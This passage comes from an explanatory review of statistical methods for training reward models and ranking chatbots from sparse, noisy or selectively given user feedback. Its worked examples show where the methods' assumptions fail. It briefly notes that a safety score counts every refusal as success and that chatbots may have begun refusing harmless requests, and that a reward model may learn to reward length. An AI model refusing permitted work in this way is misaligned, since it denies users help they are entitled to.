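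The researchers also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train chatbots. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one chatbot's safety score was 0.93 when its reward model was trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.84 under naive training. However, "satisfaction" in this dataset means that a response was relatively harmless, whereas a real user who asked for harmful instructions might be satisfied with them and copy them. The safety score also counts every refusal of a harmful request as a success, and the researchers did not test whether the chatbot had started refusing harmless requests.

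### Whether ImplicitRM is unbiased

Wang and colleagues prove that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective a developer would use with complete labels. The theorem assumes that the group probabilities in step 3 are correct, but those probabilities depend on how many users are satisfied, which the method is meant to estimate.

Copies alone may not reveal it. Suppose users copy 100 of 1,000 similar responses. At least two explanations fit equally well:

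| | 20% satisfied, 50% inclined to act | 50% satisfied, 20% inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and copied | 100 | 100 |
| Satisfied but not copied | 100 | 400 |
| Dissatisfied | 800 | 500 |

If ImplicitRM starts with the first pair of estimates, step 3 counts 100 of the uncopied responses as satisfying. Adding the 100 copied responses gives 200 out of 1,000, so the estimate stays at 20%. If it starts with the second pair, it counts 400 and the estimate stays at 50%. Fuzzy augmentation has the same problem in lending, where refitting a logistic model to its own predictions returns the original model. If ImplicitRM started at 50% for both chances and repeated the steps until nothing changed, it would end at about 32% for both, whatever the true chances were.

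The method can do better when it learns from many types of response at once, if the types share something, such as how often satisfied users copy a response. Suppose that rate is the same for every type, and that one type satisfies nearly everyone and users copy it 20% of the time. Then a type that users copy 10% of the time must satisfy about half of them. But if satisfied users copy code more often than conversation, this calculation gives the wrong answer for one of the two.

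The simulated users were equally likely to copy every type of response they liked. According to the paper's appendix, satisfied users always acted and dissatisfied users acted half the time. The researchers then hid copies at random to adjust the share of satisfied users who left one. The different rates of acting break an assumption in the method's derivation, that satisfaction and acting are independent once the text is known. This probably does little harm, because dissatisfied users leave no copy whether or not they act.

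Hiding copies at random is a bigger limitation. Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM for users who copy facts but rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it. Their simulation does not include this difference, so it does not show whether the method can correct for it. A more demanding test would hide most of the copies for some topics and few for others.

Part of the improvement also seems to come from something other than the correction. In one experiment, the researchers removed the "satisfied but not copied" group from step 3. Every uncopied response then counts as unsatisfying, so the reward model's training formula is the same as in naive training. Yet this version had an R² of 0.446 on UltraFeedback, compared with 0.146 for naive training and 0.521 for the full method. (The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which of two reduced versions scored 0.446, but the other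 scored 0.395, also far above naive training.) Different training settings might explain the gap. If so, the comparison with naive training exaggerates what the correction achieves.

The fixed language model in the main tests was a reward model that other researchers had already trained on human preferences, so it may have supplied some of the information that the copies lacked. But ImplicitRM also improved on naive training when ordinary language models were used instead. With one from Alibaba's Qwen family, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.479 with naive training and 0.755 with ImplicitRM.

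The study does not compare groups of users. As with Meta's hearts, a naive reward model could underrate what one group likes if satisfied users in that group copy fewer responses. ImplicitRM could correct this only if the text reflected the difference in copying habits and the method could distinguish that difference from lower satisfaction.

### Feedback that is wrong as well as missing

Users can also misclick, or press thumbs-up on a response they have not read properly. *CausalRM*, by a largely overlapping team (Wang, Pan and colleagues), combines a correction for such errors with propensity weighting. The method learns from clicks, copies and upvotes. Its training formula includes a model of how errors arise, which is meant to make training on noisy feedback equivalent to training on error-free feedback.

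The two corrections should be used together because weighting can magnify mistakes. If users rate a certain kind of response 2% of the time, each of those ratings is counted 50 times, including any made by a misclick.

The paper reports that chatbots trained with CausalRM improved by 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks. These gains are large, but they reflect how the chatbots behaved after training and do not directly measure how accurately the reward model predicts the opinions of users who gave no feedback.

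Propensity weighting is also limited because, according to the paper, people tend to give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. The probability of feedback then depends on the user's opinion as well as on the response, so weighting by response cannot fully correct the ratings, as in the earlier example of the loan officer. To correct them fully, the developer would have to know how many people with each opinion gave no feedback.

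The correction for errors needs outside information too. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, another paper from some of the same researchers, point out that noisy feedback generally does not reveal its own error rates. Let μ be the chance that a satisfied user's feedback is recorded as negative, and ν the chance that a dissatisfied user's feedback is recorded as positive. Then:

share of positive feedback = (1 − μ − ν) × share satisfied + ν

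If 52% of the feedback is positive, the share of satisfied users could be 52% if there are no errors, 60% if μ is 20% and ν is 10%, or 80% if μ is 35% and ν is zero.

Once the error rates are known, with μ at 20% and ν at 10%, the correction counts each positive label as 1.29 satisfied users and each negative one as −0.14. In 100 pieces of feedback, the 52 positive and 48 negative labels then add up to 60 satisfied users. CleanRM estimates separate error rates for each response, because people disagree more about some responses than others. It uses a small set of labels known to be correct, and chooses error rates that make the corrected feedback resemble the correct labels on similar responses.

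Pan and colleagues tested this on the same three datasets, with simulated errors, and gave the method 5% of the correct labels. R² rose from −0.187 to 0.343 on HelpSteer, from 0.383 to 0.483 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.652 to 0.803 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best method that used no correct labels reached 0.286, 0.458 and 0.769, which means much of the improvement was possible without them. As with ImplicitRM, the proof that CleanRM is unbiased assumes the estimated rates are right.

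A developer would need a source for the correct labels. Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or asking several people about the same response. Like paid raters, these people may not share the user's opinion.

### Estimating satisfaction from sparse ratings

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to estimate what share of a chatbot's responses satisfy users, without training a reward model. The method groups conversations by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and averages these estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations. For topics with few ratings, it pulls the estimate toward the average for all topics.

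Suppose a chatbot has 8,000 conversations about coding, which satisfy 90% of users, and 2,000 about billing, which satisfy 40%. Users rate 1% of the coding conversations and 9% of the billing ones.

| Topic | Conversations | Ratings | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 80 | 72 |
| Billing | 2,000 | 180 | 72 |
| All | 10,000 | 260 | 144 |

Only 55% of the ratings are positive, because most of them concern billing. Weighting each topic by its number of conversations gives the true figure of 80%.

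This works if ratings are missing at random within each topic. Morandi and Viswanathan think dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, and some of their models allow for it. But the data then have several explanations. If a topic has 10,000 conversations, 80 thumbs-up and 160 thumbs-down, both of these are possible:

| Share satisfied | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
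|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 1% | 8% |

Knowing how much more often dissatisfied users respond would help to choose between them, but more ratings of the same kind would not. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, half of all users are satisfied. If they are eight times as likely, 80% are.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested several models on UltraFeedback, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. They simulated ratings that depended on both topic and satisfaction, and varied the strength of the bias from 1:1 to 30:1.

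| Method | Error in estimated quality |
|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 25 to 43 points |
| Models with only weak assumptions about response rates | 22 to 33 points |
| Model with prior knowledge of response rates | 4 to 13 points |

The models with weak assumptions did little better than the plain average, even though they represented the selection process in some detail. The informed model used a rough starting estimate (a prior) of how often users respond. At one level of bias, its 95% ranges contained the true quality in all 50 trials.

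It is less certain that a developer could supply that prior. Morandi and Viswanathan describe it as two facts, the rate at which thumbs-up arrive and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh them, and argue that any developer can get both from its feedback records. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up differs from the ratio of response rates because it also depends on how many users were dissatisfied. In the example, thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by two to one. A developer who assumed from this that dissatisfied users were twice as likely to respond would conclude that 50% of users were satisfied. The same reasoning gives 50% whatever the counts, so it can't be used to measure quality.

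A developer could get the right ratio by surveying some of the users who left no rating. In the experiment, the researchers set the response rates themselves, so the results show that good prior knowledge can fix the problem, but not how accurate a real developer's prior would be.

Morandi and Viswanathan also cite a deployed chatbot whose quality was 34% according to its ratings, and they give its true quality as 83%. The 83% is an estimate from their own earlier publication, made by correcting the ratings, so it does not independently confirm that such corrections work. If all the bias came from dissatisfied users responding more often, they would have to be about 9.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied users. If they were only four times as likely, the corrected figure would be 67%.

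### Controlling who rates which responses

A developer can avoid some of these assumptions by deciding how to collect feedback instead of waiting for it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) makes this case using ideas from causal inference. It compares the conditions a reward model needs to generalize reliably with the way developers usually collect preferences, and recommends targeted interventions to make up for the limits of observational data.

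One problem it discusses is confounding, where something about the users affects both what they ask and what they like. Suppose most people who ask technical questions are experts who prefer short answers, while beginners ask simpler questions and prefer long explanations. A reward model trained on their feedback would learn that technical questions deserve short answers. It would predict most feedback correctly but serve beginners badly when they asked technical questions. More feedback from the same users would mostly repeat the pattern. The developer could instead ask both experts and beginners to judge answers to the same questions, and record each person's group.

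A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a preference, a problem called causal misidentification. If helpful answers also tend to be long, the model may reward length. A developer can test for this with pairs of answers that have the same content but different lengths. Similarly, Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to reveal biases toward particular styles.

A developer can also control collection by asking users to rate randomly chosen responses, much as a lender might approve some applicants at random. But users can ignore the request. Suppose the developer asks about 1,000 responses and gets 300 answers, of which 180 are favourable. The share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 18% to 88%. If the developer offers a small payment for answers about another 1,000 random responses and gets 700, of which 480 are favourable, the range narrows to between 48% and 78%. This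 comparison works like the one between strict and lenient judges, and is valid only if the payment changes who answers without changing what they say.

### Ranking chatbots with known selection probabilities

Websites that rank chatbots already choose which models people compare. On Arena, for example, a visitor enters a prompt and votes for the better of two models' answers. The website may favour new models or pairs that are close in rank. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rank models when these choices depend on earlier votes.

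Unequal sampling can change a ranking even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. If the website compares each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. But if most of the comparisons are between A and B, A comes first, C second and B last. If most are between B and C, B comes first, and collecting more votes in the same proportions would not change either ranking.

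Sargent and colleagues solve this by weighting each vote by the inverse of the probability that the website would choose that pair. These weights are exact, like those for a lender's random approvals, as long as the website records the probabilities it used.

Human votes are still scarce. In October 2026, the data for Arena's mathematics leaderboard were consistent with any rank from 1 to 29 for the model in first place. Sargent and colleagues therefore add predictions from a language model judge and use the human votes to correct its errors.

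Suppose the judge picks model A over B on 70% of 10,000 prompts without human votes. On a random sample of prompts with human votes, the judge picks A 68% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge overrates A by eight points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 prompts is 62%. This works even if the judge is biased, because the bias can be estimated from the votes. If the judge's predictions are uninformative, the method gives them little weight and relies mostly on the votes. With enough data, the estimate is never less precise than one based on votes alone.

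In tests based on real prompts and responses, the method gave more precise scores than human votes alone. In fully simulated tests, it reduced the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. The website needs less random sampling when the judge is better, but Sargent and colleagues prove that it cannot stop random sampling altogether if the judge is imperfect. Otherwise, it could not measure the judge's errors on pairs it had stopped comparing.

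The known probabilities cover only the choice of models. The method assumes that visitors vote on every comparison and that prompts come from a fixed population. If visitors tend to leave without voting when both answers are bad, those prompts drop out of the data, and the website can't correct for this exactly because it doesn't know how likely each visitor was to vote. The ranking also reflects the website's users, whose prompts and preferences may differ from those of other chatbot users.
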